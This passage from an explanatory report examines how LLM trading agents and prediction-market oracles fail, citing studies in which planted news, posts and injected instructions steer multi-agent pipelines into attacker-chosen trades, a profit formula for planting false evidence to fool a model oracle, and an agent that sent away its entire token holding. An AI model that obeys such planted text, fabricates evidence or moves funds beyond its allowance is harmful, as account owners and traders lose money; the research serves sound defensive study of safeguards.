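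|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news, sell | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Instructions in posts, sell | 1.6% | 4.1% | 10.5% | 21.0% |
| False news, buy | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Instructions in posts, buy | 51.2% | 28.1% | 44.8% | 33.2% |

The vote was the best design against attacks that aimed at a sale and the worst against those that aimed at a purchase. This is because on 44.6% of the days when the system wasn't going to buy, at least one honest analyst had already voted to buy, so the attacker needed only one more vote. Sell votes were apparently much rarer, and a single misled analyst was usually outvoted. When Na and colleagues tampered with both the news and the posts, the success rate of attacks aimed at a purchase rose to 68.7%.

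A vote protects least when the honest analysts are split, which is also when an operator most wants a second opinion.

Results with Qwen3-235B followed no such clear pattern. Attacks meant to trigger a purchase succeeded 43% to 69% of the time against the vote and 66% to 86% of the time against the other designs. These rates come from only 45 to 106 cases per design, because Qwen already chose to buy on most days. False news meant to trigger a sale succeeded most often, 29.0% of the time, against the design in which analysts revise their reports. Na and colleagues suspect that revision spread the false report to the other analysts, much as debate did in Wang and Saxena's study. With GPT-4.1, however, the same design resisted false news meant to trigger a purchase better than any other, so letting agents read one another's work isn't always harmful.

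Na and colleagues also propose a formula for how much of a planted signal each design preserves:

preservation score = (1 / (1 + k)) × (1 − p)

Here k is the number of times the system combines reports before the final decision, and p is 1 if it votes and 0 if it doesn't. The score is 1 for the single decision agent, 0.5 for the chain, 0.33 for the revising analysts and 0 for the vote. Its correlation with the average success rates is 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for Qwen. But each correlation is based on four designs, so one this high would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The researchers also chose the formula after seeing the results. The score of 0 for voting assumes that the other analysts always outvote a misled one, which the researchers' own purchase tests contradict.

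A final reviewer can also be a weak point. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, Na and colleagues added text to the input of a risk manager agent that made the final decision on every trade. The system then made the attacker's trade in 95.5% of possible cases for sales and 98.9% for purchases. This attack requires internal access to the system, so the figures are little guide to what someone who can only publish news could do. They show that earlier analysts and debates can't prevent such trades if nothing checks the last agent.

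Those changed decisions rarely cost much. In a simulated $100,000 account that couldn't bet against shares, a typical successful attack on the risk manager didn't change the final value, and the average attempt cost $43. Telling the system to sell does nothing when it owns no shares. Sustained attacks had a larger effect. Without an attack, the voting system beat buying and holding by 12.3 percentage points over the quarter. False news or planted instructions aimed at purchases almost eliminated that lead. The single decision agent led by 5.4 points without an attack, 1.4 under false news and 3.9 under planted instructions. The simulation leaves out trading costs, and a quarter is too short to tell which design is more profitable.

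### How a planted opinion fades

In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) followed planted posts through a trading pipeline, not just to the final trade. Their system, based on GPT-4o-mini, traded Apple shares in November 2021. One analyst read social media, another read news and a third read company accounts, and a coordinator combined their reports. The researchers added enough strongly negative posts about Apple to make up between 15% and 75% of what the social media analyst read.

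They measured how far the attack moved the forecast at each stage. When 75% of the posts were planted, the social media analyst's forecast fell by 1.41 on the system's scale, but the coordinator's fell by only 0.59 because the other two analysts diluted the false opinion. Planted posts that were positive or negative at random did little harm.

Sua and colleagues then compared five designs. The table gives the change in the month's return caused by the negative posts, in percentage points.

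| Design | 15% of posts planted | 45% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −5.2 | −5.7 | −5.4 |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −0.6 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| Two coordinators that exchange views | −0.3 | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| One coordinator looks for good news, one for bad | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Three coordinators with overlapping sources | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |

They conclude that the single agent is the most fragile design and that this holds for a second model, Qwen2.5 7B. The returns they report for Qwen only partly support this. When planted posts made up 60% or more of the total, the design with one coordinator lost slightly more than the single agent. The designs in the last two rows held up well with both models.

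One share in one month is a very small test. Sua and colleagues argue that testing more shares and months would mainly make the estimates more precise, but it could also reverse the result. Apple's price rose that November, so an agent that acted on the negative posts missed a gain. If the price had fallen, the same posts might have saved it money. The researchers also didn't add true bad news. A system in which one coordinator always argues for buying may respond as slowly to a real scandal as to an invented one.

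Sua and colleagues find that a good design helps, while Na and colleagues conclude that no design is inherently robust. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because Sua and colleagues tested only negative posts aimed at one analyst. Na and colleagues' GPT-4.1 system also resisted most attacks of that kind, but its vote failed when the attacker wanted a purchase. In both studies, most pipelines resisted attacks better than a single agent did. Testing the two-sided and overlapping coordinators against false good news would show how far the favourable result extends.

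A pipeline can also limit the damage by investing less. Yan and colleagues found that when given false news, their fixed-step agent kept about 27% of its capital invested, compared with 69% for the agent that chose its own tools. They attribute the fixed-step agent's steadier results to the constraints of its design and say that it still acted on the false stories.

### Many accounts, one model and one feed

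The same mistake can affect many separate accounts, just as it can affect separate analysts. If thousands of customers connect the same model to the same news feed, one false report could make all their accounts trade in the same direction within seconds.

Suppose that 1% of the 150,000 Robinhood customers with agent accounts ran an agent like Wang and Saxena's unattended, and that each agent put $16,000 into the same stock after a false report. Their orders would total $24 million, which is tiny compared with the daily trading in Nvidia but nearly five times the daily trading in a small company with $5 million of shares traded a day. Any danger is therefore likely to appear first in small stocks.

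This is an inference from single accounts. Wang and Saxena didn't measure how many agents read the same feed or how their orders would move the price. They assume that the agents follow nearly identical policies. But in their own tests, the agents' responses to false news varied with the model, the risk setting and the planned trade, and real customers will differ in all three.

Customers who choose different models may still make the same trade. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random, used it to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the agreement isn't all error, but choosing models at random didn't make the employers' decisions independent.

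### Evidence on herding

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, raised the same concern in February 2025. He warned that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). He gave no measurement of this risk in the remarks quoted there.

Economists usually use *herding* to mean that investors copy other people's trades and give less weight to their own information. In an *information cascade*, one investor after another does this, so later trades reveal almost nothing new. Two agents that sell because they read the same false report make the same trade, but neither is copying the other. An experiment can therefore find little herding without ruling out the risk that agents make the same mistake from a shared source.

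The main experiment is in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), which repeated classic studies of herding with language models in place of people. In these studies, each participant receives a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier participants did. Hansen and Lee are economists on the Federal Reserve's staff, but the paper is preliminary and gives their own views, not the central bank's.

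The models herded less than people. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) summarises the comparison with financial professionals who took part in one of the original experiments:

| | Language models | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that follow the private hint | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions that form part of a cascade | 0–9% | About 20% |

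The experiment is evidence against the idea that language models simply follow the crowd, and Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. It is much weaker evidence about how models would handle a false headline, because participants in the experiment receive their own hints, whereas users of one news feed all receive the same headline. A model that follows its information would then make the same trade in every account.

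The result also depends on the instructions. Hansen and Lee could induce the models to herd by explicitly telling them to maximise profit, which many owners would ask of a trading agent. The models then copied others when it was rational to do so, because other people's trades also contain information. Hansen and Lee think this improves market discipline but could still affect financial stability. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* argues that rational herding carries the same risk of extreme losses as irrational herding, since the agents end up on the same side either way.

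The evidence from simulated markets is less reassuring than the main Federal Reserve result. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports experiments in which six agents trade an asset over 50 periods, in some cases with different models in the same market. The models behave very differently, and the paper suggests that earlier studies may have found calm markets because they tested too few kinds of agent. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), which studies bubbles, finds that agents show many of the biases economists have observed in human investors, and that their trades match their stated expectations more closely than people's do. If many agents shared a false expectation, they might be less likely than people to hesitate before trading on it.

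Haoyang Liu's discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* notes that, in theory, AI could increase or reduce herding, and herding could increase or reduce stability. The most important case for regulators is a market in distress, when many investors want to sell at once. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, no experiment has yet tested whether language models herd more in those conditions.

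Brokers could begin to answer the question for real markets, because they can see which orders come from agents. After a major headline, a broker could compare the percentage of agent accounts that trade in the same direction with the percentage of ordinary accounts that do. If it also knew which model and news feed each agent used, it could separate agents that copy the market from agents that only read the same text.

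## Letting a language model settle prediction markets and contracts

When a language model acts as the oracle for a prediction market, deciding how each question resolves, one wrong answer pays the side that should have lost on every bet on that question. The loss from a model's bad trade falls only on the accounts that follow its judgement. Researchers have tested models as oracles mainly on past questions from two large prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi.

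### From the question to the payout

A typical prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Polymarket's contracts are programs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers share. The programs hold the traders' money and pay it out automatically, but they can't access information outside the blockchain, so an external source called an oracle has to supply the outcome.

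Suppose people bet on whether a mayor will resign before 1 July. The market needs rules that list the acceptable sources and define a resignation, including whether it counts if she announces on 30 June that she will leave in August. After the deadline, the oracle's software searches for news about the mayor and gives the articles and the rules to a language model. The model answers yes, no or, in some systems, "too early". If that answer is final, the contract pays out on it. If it is only a proposal, other people can object during a *challenge period* before the payout.

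Polymarket relies on UMA, which runs an *optimistic oracle*, a system in which a proposed answer stands unless somebody stakes money to dispute it. The proposer posts a bond, which UMA describes as a bounty for anyone with evidence that the answer is wrong. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) gives the challenge period as two hours to two days. If a dispute goes to a vote, holders of UMA's digital tokens decide it within 48 to 96 hours, and those who vote for the losing answer lose some of their tokens. A dispute can also end without a vote if somebody proposes a new answer and nobody disputes it.

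People usually propose the answers, and UMA reports that 98% of them go undisputed. More than 80% of the disputes are about proposals made too early, so about 0.4% of all proposals are disputed over the answer itself. These figures don't show how many answers are correct, because a wrong answer that nobody notices also goes undisputed.

Whether anyone challenges a wrong answer depends on what they stand to gain. Suppose a challenger must stake $500 and receives $250 on top of the returned stake if the challenge succeeds. Someone with no money in the market should object only if the chance of winning is above two-thirds. A trader who holds $10,000 of contracts that the wrong answer would make worthless has a much stronger reason to object. Errors are therefore more likely to go uncorrected in small markets. The same may be true of contracts between two parties, such as flight-delay insurance,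 which have no crowd of traders to check the answer.

### Accuracy by subject

Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchains, tested GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes from markets with more than $100,000 in trading. The software rewrote each question with explicit dates, collected full web pages and had the model extract the answer. According to Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, 89.3% of the answers matched the actual settlement. The match rate was 99.7% for sports, 85.0% for cryptocurrency and 84.3% for politics.

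Kota gives two reasons these figures may be too high. Chainlink didn't exclude events that GPT-4o's training data could have covered, and heavily traded markets get a lot of news coverage.

UMA has tested its own system, the Optimistic Truth Bot, on more than 3,000 live markets. UMA (2025) announced an accuracy of "upwards of 90%", but the measured rate in the same announcement is about 78%. It rises to 95% when UMA leaves out 50-50 splits and cases of "too early". Going from 78% to 95% means leaving out at least 18% of the markets, and less than 2% of human proposals are premature, so in most of the excluded cases the bot probably waited, which delays a payout but doesn't send money to the wrong side. If so, the bot would settle about 780 of 1,000 markets correctly and 40 wrongly, and give no clear answer on 180.

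The bot also relies on people's judgement. According to UMA (2025), it starts work only after a person has proposed an answer, which suggests that the evidence exists. It also rejects its own answer if the market price implies at least an 85% chance of the opposite result. Its accuracy therefore depends partly on the traders' accuracy, and someone who could push the price far enough could delay a correct answer.

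Kota's study, published in May 2026, used 1,189 Kalshi questions from markets that closed in or after May 2025, a date meant to fall after the models' training cutoffs. Three models received the same articles, up to ten per question, and answered yes or no. They were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the methods and GPT-4o in the results. Always answering "no" would have been right 59% of the time. DeepSeek, the best single model, was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence was right 83.4% of the time.

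| Subject | Chainlink, GPT-4o | UMA's bot | Kota, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 99.7% | 99.3% (with asset prices) | 92.9% |
| Elections | – | – | 91.3% |
| Politics | 84.3% | – | 79.4% |
| Cryptocurrency | 85.0% | – | 66.1% |
| Companies | – | – | 58.0% |
| All subjects | 89.3% | about 78% | 83.4% |

The source of the data may matter more than the choice of model. UMA's bot is nearly perfect on asset prices because it writes a short program that gets the price directly from an exchange. Kota's models had to find prices in web articles, which often gave forecasts or the price on another day. Kota recommends a direct lookup for price questions, which leaves little for a language model to do.

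The vote answered 12 more questions correctly than DeepSeek. Voting didn't help much because the models shared too many mistakes. Kota calls the advantage statistically significant, but the reported tests don't compare the vote with DeepSeek. Many of the questions also belong to the same markets, and when Kota counted each market once, the 95% range for the vote's accuracy was 78.9% to 84.6%.

Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and answer again, and accuracy was only 76.1%. The paper attributes this to persuasive but wrong arguments. However, the models changed just 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. A net loss of two answers can't explain a gap of seven percentage points. The models must have been less accurate before the debate began, perhaps because of different prompts, so this experiment is weak evidence against debate.

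### The cases that people dispute

Markets need a judge most when people disagree about the answer. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) examined 259 Polymarket markets that had been disputed at least once and then finally settled. Five models with web search judged each market three times, and the study compared the majority answer with UMA's final result.

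| Model | Agreed with UMA's result | Same decision in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o's decision changed between runs in about a third of the disputes, so an oracle that queried it once and paid out on the answer would sometimes settle a market by chance.

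The agreement rates of almost 90% probably make the models look better at hard cases than they are. Many disputes are only about timing, and those questions may be easy once the event is over. The 259 markets may also include some that a second proposal settled without a vote. Wen and colleagues relied on the prompt alone to stop the models from using anything published after UMA's decision, so a model could have found an article reporting the result. They also don't report how often the final answer was "no", which is the agreement rate a model would get by always answering "no". A better test would use only markets where token holders voted on the answer itself, and its search software would block web pages published after the decision.

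Kota's results suggest that the hardest questions are much harder than this. The three models were right 88.3% of the time when they all agreed, but the majority was right on only 57.8% of the 211 questions that split them two to one. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to call in a person, but 114 of the majority vote's roughly 203 wrong answers were unanimous.

A stricter filter requires the models to be unanimous and their average stated confidence to be above 0.91. Of the 563 answers that met this standard, 97.9% were correct. An operator who used this rule on 1,000 similar markets would settle about 474 automatically, get about ten of those wrong and send the other 526 to people. That would save Kalshi's staff a useful amount of work, but ten wrong payouts may still be too many if the markets are large.

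Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could identify troublesome rules before trading began. They mixed 549 markets that later had disputes with 549 that didn't, and showed four models only the rules and timestamps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 57.0% correct, against 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the text gives only weak clues, and that disputes arise mainly from events. But GPT-4o scored 40.0%, which is too low to be chance in a sample this large. Reversing its answers would have given 60.0%, better than any of the models, so the wording seems to contain clues that the models misread.

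### Unclear rules

Better evidence cannot settle some disputes. Trading exceeded $200 million in a market on whether Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. The final answer was "no". *What to do when prediction markets fail*, published by a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that favours language models as judges, notes that the BBC and other outlets had called the outfit a suit. A model that relied on news reports could reasonably have answered "yes".

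A peace deal with Iran caused a similar problem in June 2026. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports that the contract required a "permanent" peace, while the governments had reached only an interim agreement. After Venezuela's presidential election, the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. The result of the bet on that election depended on whether official information or credible reporting took priority. A model can follow the rules if they specify which source takes priority, but otherwise it has to make up its own rule.

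Models can also misread clear rules. One of Kota's questions was whether the word "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album, and the rules made clear that this meant the lyrics. One model took "Star" to be a performer's name and answered "no" with 0.75 confidence.

### Late evidence and wrong dates

The evidence that settles a contract can appear after the event, or after the model has searched for it. In November 2025, traders bet on when the American government shutdown would end. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the contract depended on the Office of Personnel Management's website, which changed a day later, so traders who had picked the 12th lost. A model that relied on the news would have answered 12 November, although the correct answer under the contract's rules was 13 November. An operator has to test whether a model follows the rules, because an answer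 that does so can look like a factual mistake.

In another of Kota's cases, the question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten articles mentioned it, and all three models answered "no". The same thing happened with a question about whether the S&P 500 would pass 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. The search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models correctly noted that forecasts don't prove anything, but then concluded from the lack of proof that the index had stayed below the mark.

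Kota required a yes or no, so the models couldn't answer that the evidence was missing. UMA's bot can answer "too early", wait five minutes and search again. Waiting helps when news is slow, but not when the search keeps returning the wrong articles. Agreement among the three models doesn't help either, because they all read the same articles.

In Chainlink's test, models also did poorly at counting events over a period or putting them in order, for example when asked whether Elon Musk posted about Dogecoin more than three times in March. News articles rarely contain such counts. UMA's bot also does poorly on bets about how often a politician will say a certain word, getting only 72% right even when the "too early" cases are excluded. Chainlink found that adding explicit dates to a question improved accuracy, but doesn't report by how much.

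### Sources that a trader can change

Traders may be able to manipulate a prediction market by changing the record used to settle it. One Polymarket contract on control of territory in Ukraine relied on a particular online map, and a16z crypto reports that somebody allegedly edited the map to influence the payout. A language model that read the map accurately would still have given the wrong answer, because the rules made the map the only evidence that counted.

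If a market's rules accept any credible report as evidence, a trader can publish a false one. Kota didn't test planted evidence, but explains that a single false page would reach all three models through their shared search. The fabricated articles described earlier, in the discussion of forecasting, show how easily such a page can change a model's answer. Kota suggests that disagreement between the models could alert a person, but this works only if the page doesn't mislead all three.

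The reward for cheating grows with the size of the market. Suppose the event clearly didn't happen, so a "yes" contract costs 5 cents, and a trader buys N of them. The trader then spends C on planting evidence, which has a probability q of making the oracle answer "yes". The average profit is

expected profit = N × (q − 0.05) − C

With invented values of 30% for q and $20,000 for C, the results are as follows.

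| Contracts bought | Cost of the contracts | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $500 | −$17,500 |
| 100,000 | $5,000 | +$5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $50,000 | +$230,000 |

The model is equally easy to fool in every row, but only the small market is safe. In practice, large purchases raise the price, attract attention, and give the traders on the other side more reason to dispute the answer. Still, the model's accuracy on past markets is a poor guide to this risk. People settled those markets, so nobody had a reason to write false evidence for a model.

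UMA's *The Economics of Truth* argues that the security of an oracle depends on the cost of corrupting it. To control the vote in UMA's system, an attacker would have to buy a large share of the tokens, and Kota says the design makes this cost more than the attacker could gain. That holds only while the tokens are worth enough compared with the bets. If a model decides alone, the attacker has to pay only for convincing evidence, which need not cost more when the bets are larger.

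### Token holders, staff and committees as judges

Human judges have conflicts of interest too. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* reproduces a Wall Street Journal analysis of a year of Polymarket and blockchain data. At least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had bet on the result. The ten largest wallets usually held more than half the votes.

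These figures show an opportunity to cheat, but not that anyone changed a result. A dispute counts among the 300 even if only one small holder had a small bet. A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. In July 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that the settlement process is open to manipulation.

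UMA penalises voters who side with the minority, which is meant to push them towards the right answer. The penalty also gives them a reason to guess how the largest token holders will vote, and in an unclear case that guess could matter more than the evidence.

Kalshi's staff settle its markets using sources named in advance, and a committee reviews ambiguous cases. Traders know who made the decision, but they have to trust one company. Conventional finance handles credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults, in a similar way. Committees of large market participants vote on whether a default has occurred, and a16z crypto notes that critics have accused these committees of secrecy and conflicts of interest.

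A language model has no bets of its own and is cheap to run. Kota puts the cost of UMA's bot at about half a cent per question. But the person who chooses the model, prompt and search tool could hold contracts. If the model and prompt are public, a trader can also test articles on a private copy before planting them.

Nobody has shown whether models or token holders judge disputes more accurately. Wen and colleagues treat the oracle's result as the right answer, so a model that corrected a bad vote would be marked wrong. Researchers could make a fair comparison by giving the rules and evidence to several independent lawyers who don't know the result, then measuring how often the models and the token holders agree with the lawyers.

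### Who proposes and who decides in 2026

There is no public sign yet that a language model has the final say on Polymarket's disputed questions. In UMA's descriptions from mid-2025, the bot made no formal proposals and only published recommendations next to those of people. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) sets the goal that "AI proposes and humans decide". An earlier version was only about 60% accurate, which UMA considered too low to use.

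Some markets already settle without people, using price data instead of a model's reading of a text. In February 2026, Polymarket opened bets on whether a cryptocurrency would rise or fall over five minutes, using prices from Chainlink. Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* claims that payouts take under five minutes, compared with one to two hours for older services. For questions about world events, Chainlink is still building a system that combines data providers, AI models and market prices. Its *Prediction Markets* already advertises "AI-assisted outcomes" with confidence scores, but gives no accuracy figures for them.

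Chainlink also wants to have a network of computers answer such questions, so that no single operator can falsify the answer. Xian, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting Large Language Models with Blockchain*, built an early version with ten computers. The same model could give different computers different answers even at temperature zero, so the researchers favoured answers that resembled the others and came from computers with a good record. With four of the ten computers dishonest, this approach improved accuracy by an average of 17.74% over the best existing method. However, the researchers counted an answer as true if it matched the honest majority, even if it was wrong.

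Polymarket is changing the software that receives the answers. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that the new version can take results from UMA, Chainlink and other sources. Trial markets run until 30 October, and Polymarket tentatively plans to use the system for new markets from 2 November. According to OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit*, the link to UMA passes on a final result automatically. The link includes a pause, but it applies before anyone proposes an answer. If a model later takes over proposing answers, the challenge period will be the main chance to catch its mistakes.

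A model that is right 85% of the time would give challengers a lot of work, because it makes 150 wrong proposals in 1,000 markets. If challengers caught 90% of them, there would be 135 justified disputes, compared with about 20 disputes of all kinds today, and 15 wrong answers would still become final. On sports, with three wrong proposals in 1,000, they would have almost nothing to do and might stop checking.

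## Limits on what one judgement can do, and who is answerable

A challenge period corrects a wrong answer only if somebody notices it in time. Other limits work even if nobody notices, because they restrict what the system can do with any answer. For example, a broker can refuse every order above $1,000, whether or not the news behind the order was true.

### Six limits and what they cost

Limits on an agent's financial actions have to be enforced outside the model. If the prompt tells an agent never to spend more than $1,000, the model still has to interpret that instruction, and planted text or faulty memory can distort its arithmetic as well as its judgement. A broker's order system only compares the order's value with the limit.

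| Limit | Who enforces it | Error it contains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position cap | Broker, or software between the model and the broker | One large trade on a wrong judgement | Smaller gains on correct judgements |
| Daily loss limit | Broker or a separate risk program | A run of losing trades | May halt trading just before a recovery |
| Approved payees | Bank or wallet software | Payment to a stranger or an impostor | Each new payee has to wait for a person |
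| Delay | Bank, wallet software or contract | A mistake that somebody can spot and cancel | Late payments and worse prices |
| Automatic stop | Broker or exchange | A faulty system that repeats the same action | False alarms leave open positions unattended |
| Human approval above a set amount | Broker or bank | A large mistake that a person would recognise | Staff time, and missed trades |

A position cap doesn't improve the judgement. Of the 2,730 decisions that Wang and Saxena's attacks changed, 95.1% involved a different action, such as selling instead of holding, and the other 4.9% involved only a different quantity. A cap would leave nearly all of these decisions changed, so the attack success rate would hardly fall even if the cap prevented most of the damage. Operators should therefore test a cap by measuring how much money is moved.

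A daily loss limit acts only after the account has lost money. Suppose an account with a loss limit of $400 a day holds $16,000 of one share, and the share opens 40% lower. The account is down $6,400 before the limit can act. With a position of $1,000, the same fall costs $400. A loss limit is more useful against a strategy that loses a little on every trade.

A loss limit can also miss an attack that makes money. In Wang and Saxena's two-month backtest, repeated false good news about Microsoft left the account $503 better off but deepened its largest fall from its peak by 16.7 percentage points. A limit on the fall from the peak is more likely to catch such an attack than one based on final profit.

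An automatic stop has to use the broker's records, not the agent's. In Yan and colleagues' test, a stop that relied on the agent's falsified records would have missed sales of shares the agent no longer owned.

A financial limit works only if it is connected to software that can block transactions. On 1 August 2012, after a faulty software update, the American broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's order against the firm, Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected the unwanted shares, but hadn't linked that account to any software that could block orders. No language model was involved, but a limit that exists only in a policy document would fail in the same way if a language model were placing the orders.

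### A 5% cap and repeated false reports

Suppose an account has $20,000 of buying power, as in Wang and Saxena's simulation, and the operator's software limits any trade based on an unconfirmed report to 5% of that amount. A decision based on a false report then moves $1,000, compared with roughly $16,000 in the simulation. If the share price falls 10% when the truth comes out, the owner loses $100 instead of $1,600. The limit also reduces gains, so a true report that raises the share price by 4% earns $40 instead of $640.

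The cap applies to each decision, but an attacker can publish more than one report. If each report leads the agent to buy another $1,000, the position grows as follows.

| False reports acted on | 5% cap per decision only | With a further cap of 10% on all unconfirmed positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 8 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| 16 | $16,000 | $2,000 |
| 20 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

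Sixteen reports are enough to cancel the cap's effect completely. Wang and Saxena put the cost of writing a report with a language model at under a cent, so the cost of writing sixteen is hardly an obstacle.

A daily total isn't enough either. An attacker who publishes one report per trading day stays within a daily limit of 5% and still reaches $16,000 in a little over three weeks. The second cap has to count every open position based on an unconfirmed report, including positions from earlier days, until somebody confirms the report or the system sells. It should cover all companies together, since the sixteen reports could concern sixteen different shares. If false bad news makes the agent sell what false good news made it buy, the position closes and no longer counts towards the cap, but the owner pays trading costs both ways, so the number of trades needs a limit too.

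Whether to cap sales needs a separate decision. If the 5% cap also applies to shares the account already owns, an owner with $20,000 of shares sells only $1,000 of them after a true report of fraud, and loses $7,600 on the rest if the price falls 40%. Without a cap on sales, one false report can make the account sell all its shares. Which is worse depends on how easily the owner can buy them back. A reasonable compromise is a looser cap on selling shares the account owns and a strict one on betting against shares it doesn't own.

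Wang and Saxena propose setting the cap on each trade according to how far the system can trust the report that prompted it. Software scores each report from 0 to 1 by checking it against the agent's market data, a table of company names and other sources, then multiplies the maximum trade by that score. If the maximum were 25% of a $20,000 account, or $5,000, a report scoring 0.2 could move $1,000 and one scoring 0.9 could move $4,500. They expect operators to adopt something like this early, because it needs only an extra check and a change in the format of the agent's answer.

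The proposal is untested, and a cap that rises with a source's trust score fails when an unreliable source scores well. The hacked Associated Press account would presumably have scored very well. A fixed ceiling that no score can raise would limit the worst case to an amount known in advance.

### The agent that gave away its tokens

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent a stranger its entire holding of a memecoin. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 and told it to make no mistakes. Strangers then created the memecoin, named it after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* recounts that a user on X asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent tried to send about $300 worth of the memecoin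 but sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens.

Reports disagree about what the tokens were worth. *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) cites The Block's figure of about $250,000. SolanaFloor gives $441,000, as does the machine-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). The recipient reportedly got only about $40,000, because there were too few buyers for that many tokens at once. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt because the token's price rose with the attention. The blockchain records the transfer, but the claim that it was a mistake rests mainly on Pash and the agent's own posts.

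The explanations differ too. Sikder describes a transfer of 1,000 times the intended number of tokens, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. In Pash's later account, the agent's session had crashed, and the new session had no record of the large allocation already in the wallet. The agent bought a few tokens for the tip, saw 52 million in the wallet, treated them all as the new purchase and sent them.

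If Pash is right, the agent understood the request but misjudged what was in its wallet, so a model that reads messages better would have made the same transfer. The OECD entry instead attributes the transfer to a misreading of the user's plea.

A limit of $500 per payment, enforced by the wallet software, would have stopped the transfer. The limit has to be in dollars, so the software also needs a reliable price for the token. A cap of 5% of the holding would have allowed a payment of about $12,500 even at the lower valuation, about forty times the intended tip. A list of approved payees would have blocked the transfer, but it would also have blocked all other tips to strangers, which the agent was partly meant to send. A delay would have helped only if Pash had checked the wallet in time. Sikder found no indication that anyone reversed the transfer.

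Pash had written that developers should shape an agent's personality and motivations and avoid telling it what not to do. A payment limit in the wallet is compatible with that advice, since developers don't have to tell the agent about it.

### Whether a person would catch the mistake

Human approval is the only one of the six limits that can check whether a trade makes sense, but it is also the easiest to overload. If a system produces 500 orders a day and a person spends five minutes on each, the reviews take almost 42 hours. Reviewing only the 25 largest takes about two hours. Khatchadourian and Franco quote the business columnist Gene Marks, who complains that people spend the time AI saves them on checking its work.

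An approval threshold has the same gap as a per-decision cap. If only orders above $2,000 need approval, sixteen orders of $1,000 go through without human review. The threshold should apply to the running total as well.

People often miss errors even when the system shows them a warning. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. According to the 2024 penalty notice from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's software blocked $255 billion of the order outright and showed a pop-up list of warnings for the rest. The trader could dismiss the list without scrolling through it, and that part of the order went through. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

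At Knight Capital, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, partly because the firm hadn't designed those messages as alerts.

The approver in a trading app has a different task, which is to accept or reject a machine's proposal. The best evidence on how well people do this comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast scans alongside a category they believed an AI system had suggested. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A customer who gets a phone notification while a share price is moving has less training and less time than these radiologists, but may also be more suspicious of an agent than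 a radiologist is of hospital software.

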